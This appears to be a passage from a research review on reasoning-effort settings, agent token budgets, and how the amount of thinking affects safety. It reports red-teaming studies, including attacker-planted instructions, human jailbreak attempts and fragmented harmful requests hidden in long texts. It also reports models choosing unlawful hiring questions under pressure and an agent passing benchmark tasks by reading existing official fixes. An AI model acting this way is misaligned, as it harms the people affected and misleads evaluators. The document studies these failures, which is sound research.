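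As a preliminary check, Hu and Wang compared the average amount of thinking at high and low effort. The ratio was about 1.0 on arithmetic. The absolute differences were larger on tasks with longer reasoning, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting limits how much the model may generate, while training determines how it divides its tokens among problems.

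### A ceiling or a multiplier

This reading conflicts with Anthropic's description of Claude, in which lower effort means less thinking about the same problem. Suppose that at high effort a model uses 300 tokens on an easy problem and 6,000 on a hard one. A ceiling of 2,000 tokens would leave the easy problem at 300 and cut the hard one to 2,000. A setting that divides all thinking by three would cut the easy problem to 100 and the hard one to 2,000. Anthropic's description is closer to the second case, but the reduction can be larger on the easiest problems, where Claude can skip thinking altogether.

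Hu and Wang's arithmetic result is consistent with a ceiling on reasoning length, but also with a model that already reasons about as briefly as it can on simple sums and so has little left to cut. Runs that bunch together just below some length would be clearer evidence of a ceiling, but Hu and Wang do not report such a pattern.

Other work on the same two models suggests that the effort setting does not act only as a ceiling on reasoning length. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, note that gpt-oss receives its effort level as a line of text in the system message. No separate mechanism cuts the reasoning off. They also trained a classifier that guessed the level from the first 64 tokens of reasoning with 70% accuracy, compared with about 33% for random guessing. In the smaller model, low-effort reasoning opened with more digits and mathematical operators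 and fewer mentions of alternative approaches. A limit that acts only when the model reaches it could not change the opening, although a model might learn to plan for a limit from the start.

The multiplier that Sun and colleagues propose fits commercial models better than a ceiling does. They found that costs kept rising with effort even on tasks that a model solved at every level, where a ceiling should seldom have mattered. The seven-fold increase for GPT-6.1 Sol also suggests a multiplier. Hu and Wang acknowledge that they tested only one family of models, and with 12 combinations of model and task, their statistical tests were inconclusive. Their result gives good reason to expect the effort setting to have little effect on simple problems in gpt-oss, but it is weak evidence about effort settings in general.

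### Why shorter reasoning may only mean stopping sooner

If a model's reasoning is shorter at low effort and its accuracy drops little, the model may be reasoning more efficiently, or it may only be stopping sooner. Suppose two runs both reach the right answer after 400 tokens, but one stops there and the other checks its work for another 2,000 tokens. Comparing their total lengths makes the first run look six times as efficient, even though its reasoning up to the answer was no better.

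To separate the two possibilities, Carlon and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same question at the same length and recorded whether each had finished. They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. If a run had finished, they generally kept its answer. If not, they ended the reasoning and took the answer letter the model gave the highest probability. As a check, they replaced the reasoning with reasoning about a different question. Accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points, so the unfinished reasoning contained information about the answer.

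### Qwen3-14B with a stated limit

In the first part of the study, Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B how many thinking tokens it could use and asked it to choose a suitable strategy. They let it reason three times on each question at each limit.

| Stated limit | GPQA Diamond: median length | Within limit | MMLU-Pro: median length | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,487 | – | 1,094 | – |
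| 512 | 3,741 | 1.9% | 885 | 23.6% |
| 2,048 | 3,647 | 29.6% | 881 | 77.5% |
| 8,192 | 3,699 | 90.6% | 929 | 96.4% |
| 16,384 | 3,925 | 99.2% | 905 | 99.6% |

The prompt shortened typical reasoning by 12% to 17%, but the number in it made almost no difference. Raising the limit 32-fold on the same question lengthened the reasoning by about 4% on GPQA Diamond and 6% on MMLU-Pro. This gives a responsiveness r, as defined earlier, of between 0.01 and 0.02, about the same as for s1-32B with its step limits. Compliance was near-perfect at 16,384 tokens because the model rarely needed that many.

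Carlon and colleagues also looked for the stated limit in the model's internal activations. Just before the reasoning began, a simple classifier could identify which of the four limits the prompt had given with over 90% accuracy. During the reasoning, its accuracy mostly fell to chance. This suggests that poor counting is only part of the problem, because a model that no longer represents its limit cannot count towards it. However, the model may still have stored the limit in a more complicated form that a simple classifier would miss.

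When the researchers stopped both runs at the same length, stating the limit did not consistently improve accuracy. The differences ranged from −0.9 to +2.0 points across the two tests and four lengths, and only the largest, on MMLU-Pro at 512 tokens, was clearly above zero.

A plain request to be very concise and reach a usable answer quickly shortened responses more than stating a token limit did. Carlon and colleagues compared this request with seven other added instructions on MMLU-Pro, using eight runs per question. The request cut the median length from 1,083 tokens to 679, while stating a limit of 512 tokens gave a median of 900 and stating 2,048 gave 921. When they stopped the runs at 512 tokens, the request raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%. Matching the stated limit to the actual cutoff made no measurable difference.

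The gain from the concise instruction breaks down according to which of the two runs had finished by 512 tokens:

| State of the pair at 512 tokens | Share of pairs | Accuracy gain within group (points) | Contribution to total gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither had finished | 61.9% | +4.0 | +2.5 |
| Only the concise run had finished | 17.8% | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Only the ordinary run had finished | 1.7% | −7.5 | −0.1 |
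| Both had finished | 18.7% | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Each contribution is the share multiplied by the gain, and the contributions add up to the 3.8 points. Some of the improvement came from earlier stopping, but most came from pairs in which neither run had finished. Part of the gain in those pairs arose because the instruction was still in the prompt when the researchers read out the answer. When they used the ordinary prompt to read out both answers, the gain among unfinished pairs was 2.7 points. The instruction therefore seems to have improved the first 512 tokens of reasoning as well as making the reasoning shorter overall. At 2,048 tokens, the overall gain had shrunk to 1.0 point, which is within the margin of error.

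### gpt-oss with its trained effort levels

Carlon and colleagues let the two gpt-oss models finish a run at low or medium effort, cut off a high-effort run on the same question at the same length, and compared the answers. The lower-effort runs were more accurate in all eight combinations of model, test and effort level, by 14.5 to 26.3 points. This comparison favours the lower setting by design, because the high-effort run is cut off at the point where the lower-effort run finished.

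When all the runs were compared at a fixed 512 tokens, lower effort still scored higher, by 2.8 to 19.0 points. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points of this. Pairs in which neither run had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points, and the difference within that group was never clearly distinguishable from zero. At this length, lower effort helped gpt-oss mostly by making it commit to an answer sooner. Adding a numerical limit to the effort setting brought no general improvement.

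The better effort setting depends on whether the user has a deadline. Low or medium effort suits someone who will cut the model off at 512 tokens, but high effort can still be more accurate if the model has time to finish.

At lower effort, the model also more often gave the correct option almost no probability. After finished low- or medium-effort reasoning, that probability was below 1 in 10,000 on 21% to 36% of answers, compared with 0.2% to 12% for high-effort reasoning cut off at the same length. When the model settles on a wrong answer, its probabilities show little uncertainty, so a system that relies on them to decide when to retry at higher effort could miss many of these mistakes.

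The study covers only two families of open models, and its main tests are multiple-choice. It also does not compare stated limits directly with trained effort levels, because each model family received a different treatment.

### What higher effort buys

Higher effort usually raises average accuracy but uses more tokens. In *Exstill*, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that raising the numerical effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifts its average score on eight benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, with roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens. The top levels often add less. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that moving GPT-5.2 from medium to xhigh effort gained 2.3 points on the 2025 AIME and 1.5 on MMLU-Pro, but lost half a point on LiveCodeBench's programming tasks. Anthropic similarly says that most of the gain for Claude Fable 5.2 is already present at high effort.

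Higher effort can make a model perform much worse. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten commercial models on tasks that involve operating a computer. Moving from low to high effort significantly improved five of them and left four unchanged, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. Each task allowed 20 steps, and the model used them up on repetitive reasoning, reaching the limit in 91.9% of its failures.

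Sun and colleagues looked at individual tasks as well as averages. On the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, each of their eight models failed some tasks at its highest effort level that it had solved at its lowest. At xhigh effort, GPT-5.6-sol failed eight tasks it had solved at high and solved five it had failed, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

These losses are weaker evidence against high effort than they appear, because Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per level. If a model has an even chance of solving a task at both levels, a single run at each will show a loss a quarter of the time. Their follow-up with four runs per task found reversals at about the rate expected by chance. Even if extra thinking never makes the model worse, a user who runs a task once can't count on the higher setting to solve it whenever the lower one would have.

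The evidence on cost is stronger. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, raising GPT-5.6-sol's effort from low to xhigh increased its average cost from $0.27 to $1.24 on tasks it solved at every effort level. The number of model calls nearly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4. Input charges, which include rereading the growing history, rose from $0.17 to $0.60, accounting for almost half of the increase in cost.

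Some of the apparent benefit of high effort on this benchmark also came from finding existing answers. The original tasks included each project's version history, which could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

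Claude Sonnet 5 also did more checking at higher effort, averaging 6.6 checking steps at its lowest level and 12.3 at its highest on Terminal-Bench tasks that it passed at both.

### Starting low and retrying

Since the right effort level depends on the task, Sun and colleagues asked models to choose their own level from the task description. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. Sun and colleagues got better results with a simpler policy of running every task at the lowest effort that includes reasoning, checking the result, and rerunning only the failures at the highest effort.

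This policy, which they call naïve laddering, matched or exceeded the success rate of always using the highest level for every model and benchmark. That result is nearly guaranteed, because the policy keeps every low-effort success and adds whatever the highest level solves on the second attempt. The savings are more informative, with the median model saving 25.3% on the 2026 AIME, 41.5% on GPQA Diamond and 15.5% on the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro.

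A short calculation shows when laddering pays. Let p be the share of tasks solved at low effort, and let c_low and c_top be the average costs per task at the two levels. Then:

average cost with laddering = c_low + (1 − p) × c_top

This is less than c_top whenever p is greater than c_low/c_top. If the highest level costs 2.5 times as much as the lowest, the model has to solve more than 40% of the tasks at low effort. The real threshold is probably higher, because the tasks that need a second attempt tend to be harder and therefore more expensive. On Terminal-Bench, laddering raised the success rate of all eight models but increased the cost for four of them. Laddering also requires a reliable way to check answers, which many users do not have.

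### What users cannot see

OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens each response used and can provide a summary of the reasoning, but it does not show users the raw text. Sun and colleagues therefore compare reasoning effort to what economists call a credence good. The buyer of such a good, car repair for example, cannot tell even afterwards how much of it was necessary. Similarly, a user who gets a correct answer at high effort cannot tell whether low effort would have been enough. Sun and colleagues want providers to make reasoning charges verifiable and to specify what each effort level controls.

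Hidden reasoning also limits what researchers can find out. Carlon and colleagues had to store every reasoning token, cut the reasoning at a chosen point and restart the model from there, which an outsider cannot do when the provider withholds the reasoning. If such a model uses fewer tokens at low effort, it could be reasoning more compactly, stopping earlier or both.

Reasoning token counts and reported effort levels can both be misleading. Google notes that when users set the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash to zero, text that resembles reasoning may still appear in the answer. OpenAI lets users change the effort level partway through a conversation with some models, but each response still reports the level from the original request, so anyone auditing a log would have to look for the changes separately.

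Anthropic says that setting effort to a model's default produces exactly the same behaviour as leaving the setting out. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) tested this claim on Claude Sonnet 5, whose default is high, using the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME. Moon called the model five times per problem with effort set to high and five times with the setting left out.

| | Effort set to high | Effort left out |
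|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 92.7% | 91.3% |
| Average cost per call | $0.080 | $0.070 |
| Median cost per call | $0.042 | $0.041 |
| Highest cost of a call | $0.587 | $0.533 |

The difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error, but the difference in average cost, about one cent per call, is not. This is weak evidence that the two forms of request behave differently. The median costs are almost equal, so most of the gap comes from a few expensive calls. Moon also always sent the explicit request first.

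The spread of costs within each column is more informative for anyone who treats an effort level as a budget. When the effort setting was left out, the most expensive call cost 13 times as much as the median call, although every call used the same model, exam and settings.

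## Agents given a budget for a whole task

Moon found that the cost of a single call can vary widely even when the settings stay the same. A task budget may have to cover dozens of calls and the results the tools return.

### Why the cost of a task is hard to predict

An agent's software usually sends the model the full history of the task with every call. Suppose that the first call reads L tokens and that each call, together with its tool result, adds g tokens to the history. Over K calls, the model reads:

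total input = K × L + g × K(K − 1)/2

If L is 5,000 and g is 2,000, the model reads 480,000 tokens over 20 calls and 1.76 million over 40, which is about 3.7 times as many.

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting method built around this effect. When GPT-5.4 fixed faults in real software projects from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, input made up 99% of its tokens. A cap on thinking would directly limit only part of the remaining 1%, although it might also change how many steps the agent takes.

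The number of steps is hard to predict because it depends on what the tools return. A fix may work at once or fail its tests several times. Ouyang and colleagues report that token use on the same task can vary more than tenfold between runs. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found differences of up to 30 times, but these are extremes. When they ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems, the most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

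The apparent difficulty of a task is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on it. In the same study, 11.1% of the problems that experts expected to take over an hour used fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes. Agents went back to view and edit the same files more often in high-token runs. Accuracy rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the run with the second fewest and then levelled off, so a budget that cuts off the runs that use the most tokens may lose few correct solutions.

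### Anthropic's task budgets

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a budget that the model is told about and expected to manage itself. The feature is in beta on most recent Claude models. The user sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens, and Anthropic's servers add a countdown to the text that Claude reads. The user does not receive the countdown and has to add up the tokens separately.

In the documentation's example, a user asks Claude to check a software project for security problems and sets a budget of 100,000 tokens. Claude makes two tool calls and then writes a report, so the whole task takes three requests.

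| Request | New tool result | Tokens Claude generates | Counted against the budget | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 5,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 7,200 | 81,000 |

Thinking, tool calls, tool results and the final report each count against the budget once. The user's software resends the earlier messages with the second and third requests, but these copies don't count again. Altogether, the three requests send about 20,800 tokens and Claude generates 15,000, but the budget falls by only 19,000.

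The gap widens on longer tasks. In the 20-call example above, the countdown would fall by about 40,000 tokens while the model read 480,000. Providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored, but Bai and colleagues found that rereading it was still the largest cost in every phase of Claude Sonnet 4.5's work. A task budget therefore measures new work and is a poor way to limit spending.

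A new message from the user starts a new budget unless it contains tool results. But the countdown currently includes earlier exchanges that remain in the conversation, so a second task starts with less than its nominal budget. Users can also shrink the budget by accident if their software subtracts the tokens already used but still resends the full history. The server then counts those tokens again, and Claude may finish too early.

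Anthropic calls the task budget "a soft hint, not a hard cap". Claude may exceed it when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. The enforced limit applies to the output of each request, so a cap of 64,000 tokens still allows 1.28 million over 20 requests. An operator who needs a firm limit on the whole task has to use software that counts the tokens and stops the agent at the limit.

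*Token Budgets* (2026) tested a gateway that counted each call's tokens only after the call finished. The gateway could block the next call but not the one that broke the limit, so it overshot by the number of tokens that call used. Calls tend to use more tokens as the history grows, so the overshoot is larger on long tasks. Reserving enough tokens before each call avoids this, but it may stop the agent with some of its budget unused.

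### When the budget is too small

Anthropic warns that if the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding job that takes hours, Claude may decline the task, attempt a much smaller version of it, or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic advises users who see unexpected refusals to raise the budget before changing anything else.

An agent that declines a task stays well within its budget, so a test of task budgets has to record how much of the task the agent completed as well as how many tokens it used. *Task budgets* gives no figures for how often Claude declines, stops early or overruns.

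Anthropic suggests measuring usage on a sample of tasks without a budget, then starting with a budget at the 99th percentile, which only one task in a hundred exceeds. This should avoid most refusals, but because few tasks would exceed such a generous limit anyway, a low rate of overruns would be little evidence that the model can control its usage.

### Whether agents can forecast their spending

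To manage a budget well, an agent needs some idea of how much work remains. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four environments: the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that require several searches, software repair, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space.

Five agents each worked first without a budget, and their runs were recorded. Each run was then replayed up to each step, and the same model was asked how much more it would need. The model had to give a range or say that the task couldn't be completed within the limit. Because the model was asked afterwards, forecasting didn't add to what the original run used.

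The results for software repair were:

| Model | Tasks solved | Ranges that contained the true remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 6.5% |

GPT-5.2 Instant solved fewer tasks than three of the other models but had the highest hit rate, though wider ranges are easier to hit. Lin and colleagues conclude that budget awareness is largely separate from ability, and report a correlation of about 0.35 between the two.

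That figure is uncertain. The paper reports it for the hit rate in one place and for predictions of success or failure in another. Recalculating from the published results for the 15 combinations of model and environment that have a success rate gives about 0.45 for either measure. With so few combinations, the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one. They do show that a capable agent can forecast badly, since even Opus 4.7 missed the true cost about 70% of the time on software repair.

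In all 20 combinations, the models underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On runs that failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Bai and colleagues also found that agents underestimated their total token use before starting, even though they could inspect the project first. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39.

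Some of this error may be unavoidable at the start of a task, because watching the run helps a forecaster more than studying the task description. Ouyang and colleagues asked agents for ranges that should contain the true cost 90% of the time. The ranges contained it 52.7% of the time before the task began and 77.0% when the agents forecast the remaining cost during the run. The researchers' own forecaster, a statistical model trained on past runs, reached 82.0% and 91.2%. Its typical error was slightly larger than the best competing method's before the start, but 27.8% smaller once the agent had begun work.

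### What better forecasts can save

Even imperfect forecasts can save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that if software stopped each run when the model first output a forecast that the task was impossible, it would save 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant's forecasts would save the most tokens but produce the most false alarms.

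In a similar replay on software repair tasks, Ouyang and colleagues compared their forecaster with a fixed token limit. The forecaster used 21.3% fewer tokens on average, and the same share of runs reached their recorded end. A run can reach its end without solving the problem, so the comparison does not show that the forecaster preserved accuracy.

Training improves some parts of forecasting more than others. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to forecast costs in Sokoban. Training it to imitate examples raised its accuracy at predicting success or failure from 25.5% to about 90%. The model was less accurate at predicting cost ranges, which contained the true cost 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after both imitation and reinforcement learning. The midpoint of the range was typically off by 28%.

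Reinforcement learning failed without the examples, because the model either labeled every task impossible or gave answers in an invalid format. The skill also transferred poorly, with models trained on one task keeping only 17% to 36% of their forecasting score on another.

### Whether showing the remaining budget changes behaviour

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested a display called Budget Tracker on agents that answer questions by searching the web. The budget limited tool calls rather than tokens, and software enforced it. After each tool result, the display showed how many calls the agent had used and had left. The agent also received advice at the start on how to adapt to the remaining budget.

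With a limit of 100 calls per tool, the display raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points across three models and three sets of questions. A more detailed comparison used Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions.

| Calls allowed per tool | Budget shown | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ | 10.3% |
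| 10 | yes | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ | 12.8% |
| 100 | no | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ | 12.6% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that an agent with the display and a limit of 10 calls matched the accuracy of the 100-call agent at 31% lower cost. However, it spent 31% more than an agent without the display that had the same 10-call limit. The display seems to have led the agent to use more of its allowance, which helped because the ordinary agent tended to stop too soon. When allowed 100 searches without the display, an agent used about 14.

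The display also told the agent to make the best use of its resources, so the gain may not come from the numbers alone. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, controlled for this kind of effect with a placebo. They gave a 30-billion-parameter open model faulty programs to repair, with a budget of 1,532 tokens that allowed about two attempts. In some conditions they stated the budget, and in the placebo condition they added a neutral sentence of similar length saying that the task was part of an automated evaluation.

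| Budget enforced | Added sentence | Programs repaired | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | none | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| No | states the budget | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Yes | none | 53.5% | 630 |
| Yes | neutral | 60.7% | 602 |
| Yes | states the budget | 57.9% | 609 |

Enforcing the budget without mentioning it lowered the success rate by 20 points. Stating the budget recovered 4.4 of those points, but a neutral sentence recovered 7.2, so the gain is not evidence that knowing the budget helped. A countdown after each attempt did no better than a neutral message, with a success rate of 58.0% for the countdown and 58.7% for the message.

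The agent used about six times the stated budget when nothing enforced it. Stating the budget in the prompt lowered average use by 8%, but this is weak evidence that the agent economised. A quarter of the runs without any budget continued to a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, and those runs used nearly all the tokens. Fifteen fewer runs reached that limit when the prompt stated the budget, which is enough to explain the whole reduction.

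The two studies' findings may be compatible. A web agent with dozens of calls left can choose between searching more widely and reading more closely, while an agent that can make only two repairs has little to plan. Tool calls are also easier to count than tokens. But Liu and colleagues did not test a neutral message for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from knowing the budget. Neither study tested a model that its developer had trained to follow a countdown, as Anthropic's page implies Claude was.

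### Letting software manage the budget

The software can also use the remaining budget to decide what the agent does next. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, did this with a tree search, in which the agent explores several lines of work and can return to any of them. After each step, the same model scores how much progress the step made. The software then chooses which branch to continue, with a probability proportional to:

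weight = V^(1/r)

V is the branch's score, and r is the fraction of tokens or tool calls that remains, whichever is lower. If two branches score 0.6 and 0.3, the software chooses the better one 67% of the time with the full budget left and 94% of the time with a quarter left. The search therefore starts broadly and narrows as the budget runs out. If the budget is nearly gone and the model still has no answer, the software makes it answer from its best branch.

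Li and colleagues compared this with running separate attempts until the budget ran out and taking a majority vote. On four sets of questions that require several searches, gpt-oss-20b answered 33.8% correctly with the first method and a budget of 5 tool calls and 2,000 output tokens. The voting method scored 19.4% with the same budget and 33.4% with four times as much.

A further test with a budget of 10 tool calls measured what each part of the method adds. Tree search with random choices scored 21.5%, below the 26.8% of majority voting. Adding the progress scores raised it to 30.9%, and also using the remaining budget to choose branches raised it to 38.8%. Although the tasks and models differ, this last gain is much larger than those from Budget Tracker, which suggests that information about the budget helps most when the system reliably acts on it.

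### Bad forecasts and overspending

An agent can exceed its budget because it misjudges the cost of the task, or because it foresees the cost and continues anyway. If B is the budget, F is the agent's forecast of its total use and n is what it actually uses, then:

n − B = (n − F) + (F − B)

An agent's overrun has two parts, the forecasting error and the overrun that the agent predicted. Suppose two agents have a budget of 100,000 tokens and both use 150,000. The first had forecast 80,000, so it expected to stay within the budget and was wrong by 70,000. The second had correctly forecast 150,000 and exceeded the budget anyway. Better forecasting could help the first agent, but the second needs training that rewards it for keeping to the budget, or software that stops it.

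None of these experiments measures both an agent's forecasts and its spending against a stated budget. Lin, Bai and Ouyang and their colleagues measured forecasts, but their agents had no stated budget. In *BAGEN*, a model sometimes declared a task impossible at a point where it had carried on in the original run. This resembles knowingly overspending, but nobody had asked the agent to economise during that run. Nabi and colleagues measured spending against a stated budget but did not ask for forecasts. In the experiments by Liu and Li and their colleagues, hard limits largely ruled out overspending.

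Agents can also stop far too early. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could turn their abilities into cheap, reusable products within a token budget. In 39 of 60 runs, the agent ended the work by marking the task complete. One agent handed in a partial file of 49 answers with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. Some agents that ran out of tokens did substantially better without the limit, but for most agents the budget was not the main reason for poor results.

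To test directly whether poor forecasting explains why agents exceed their budgets, researchers could state a budget without enforcing it and ask agents to forecast their total use at several points in the run. Being asked might remind agents to use less, so a comparison group should work under the same budget without being asked. If agents correctly forecast an overrun and kept going, poor forecasting could not explain it.

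## Safety tests run at different amounts of thinking

Limiting a model's thinking could change how safely it behaves as well as how many problems it solves. Researchers test this by giving a model the same prompts at different amounts of thinking and counting how often it refuses a harmful request, follows an instruction planted by an attacker or breaks a rule. Models behave far better with more thinking on some tasks, but on others it makes little difference or makes them behave worse.

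### What else can change with the effort

Comparing different amounts of thinking is fair only if nothing else changes, which is hard to arrange with commercial models. In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) tested whether models obey US employment law. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0 without thinking and at temperature 1 with it, because its thinking mode requires temperature 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, so a difference in the results could come from the thinking or the temperature.

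The amount of thinking can also be uncertain. In *HireWatch*, the "off" setting for Gemini 2.5 Pro requested one token of reasoning, and the researchers could not verify that the model did no reasoning. For Sonnet, they had no count of thinking tokens, so they used the length of the returned thinking text instead.

A model can also look safer just by refusing more prompts of every kind. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) therefore measures both the share of harmful prompts a model complies with and the share of harmless prompts it refuses. If more thinking lowers the first share and raises the second, the model has become more cautious but may be no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

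### OpenAI's early tests and what followed

In January 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) that more thinking made o1-preview and o1-mini harder to manipulate. In one group of tests, they gave the models mathematics problems and told them to ignore a marked passage. An attacker controlled that passage and tried to make the model give a chosen answer, such as 42. At any fixed strength of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as thinking increased. When the attacker wanted seven times the correct answer, the success rate rose at first, apparently because the model needed some thinking to work out the wrong answer.

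The researchers also asked 40 people, who did not know which of five levels of thinking they faced, to get o1-preview to break its content policies. The researchers collected 20 successful prompts per level and then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Measure | Level 1 (least thinking) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
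| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The lowest level was clearly the weakest, but the middle three took about the same number of attempts.

Extra thinking helped little when an automated attacker could reword a harmful request freely. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from the request, and answering the reworded version might not break any policy.

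In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used budget forcing to set the thinking of 12 open models at between 100 and 16,000 tokens, and found a similar split. The share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75% over that range. The prompt told the model not to follow such instructions, so it had a clear rule to apply. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of openly harmful requests at every budget.

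Another follow-up, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), found that extra computation improves robustness more in models that are already robust. An operator with a poorly defended model may therefore gain little by letting it think longer.

### Harm that the model has to piece together

The largest gains from reasoning effort come from a task where the harm is hidden. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split 100 harmful requests into incomplete fragments and scattered them through long, unrelated texts. The final question was neutral, so the model had to combine the fragments before it could recognise the harmful aim.

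Their safety ratio is the share of responses that do not fully carry out the harmful aim. For gpt-oss-120b, averaged over three ways of splitting the requests, it was:

| Effort | Fragments alone | Fragments within 64,000 tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

With the long text, high effort raised the ratio by 51 points, though more than a third of responses were still unsafe. When the whole request appeared in the text, the model's ratio was at least 98% at its standard setting, so it could recognise these aims when someone stated them.

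The reasoning of the smaller gpt-oss-20b suggests why higher effort helped. With 16,000 tokens of surrounding text, the model combined the fragments without recognising the harm in 72.7% of runs at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. The share of safe responses rose from 7% to 76%.

The safety ratio counts an incomplete answer as safe, and the effort comparison covers only harmful aims, so some of the gain could come from a general tendency to refuse more. But the gains are so large that neither weakness is likely to account for all of them. There is also a problem with the paper's overall averages for gpt-oss-120b, which are 27.0%, 64.6% and 80.4%. The first is too low to be a plain average over the three context lengths tested, because 72% and 12% alone would put that average at 28% or higher.

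### Pressure from an employer

Two studies of models in business roles seem to disagree about whether thinking helps a model resist pressure. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026), models reviewed company documents with ambiguous signs of danger, such as a rise in workplace accidents that a safety coordinator played down. Telling the models that their main objective was to maximise profit raised the share of judgements that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points on average across eight models.

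OpenAI's o4-mini was the most susceptible, with an increase of 20.7 points. In a smaller follow-up, the increase was about 20 points at low and default effort but only 3 at high effort. Because each combination of conditions had only 10 runs, So calls this result preliminary. If So used all three documents, each rate would rest on about 30 runs. The standard error of the 17-point drop could then be as large as 18 points, so chance could easily produce it. Other measures moved the same way, but they came from the same runs. Grok 3 Mini was the other susceptible model in the follow-up, but So gives no figure for it.

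*HireWatch* is larger and its results are less encouraging. Nghiem and colleagues asked models to choose 25 interview questions from a list of 200, of which 50 were unlawful under US federal law. Their measure is the Illegal Selection Rate (ISR):

ISR = unlawful questions selected ÷ all questions selected

A model choosing at random would average 25%. In some prompts, the researchers added a manager's memo asking the model to probe candidates' personal lives, or a company policy requiring it to cover such areas. They ran each combination of model, pressure and effort 100 times.

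| Model | Pressure | Thinking off or minimal | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Job details only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Manager's memo | 51.1% | 35.5% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Company policy | 63.4% | 80.0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | Job details only | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Manager's memo | 8.4% | 12.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Company policy | 20.0% | 35.1% | 35.0% |
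| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Job details only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Manager's memo | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Company policy | 14.5% | 17.3% | 22.8% |

With no pressure, thinking hardly mattered because the models already chose almost no unlawful questions. Under the company policy, Gemini and Qwen both chose clearly more unlawful questions at low effort than with minimal or no thinking. Gemini's count rose from about 16 in 25 to 20, and Qwen's from 5 to 9. Under the manager's memo, Gemini's average improved, but the typical pair of runs showed no change, so a minority of runs must account for it. Qwen's results were nearly equal at low and high effort, but its reasoning grew by only 4% to 11% between the two settings, so this is little evidence about the effect of longer thinking.

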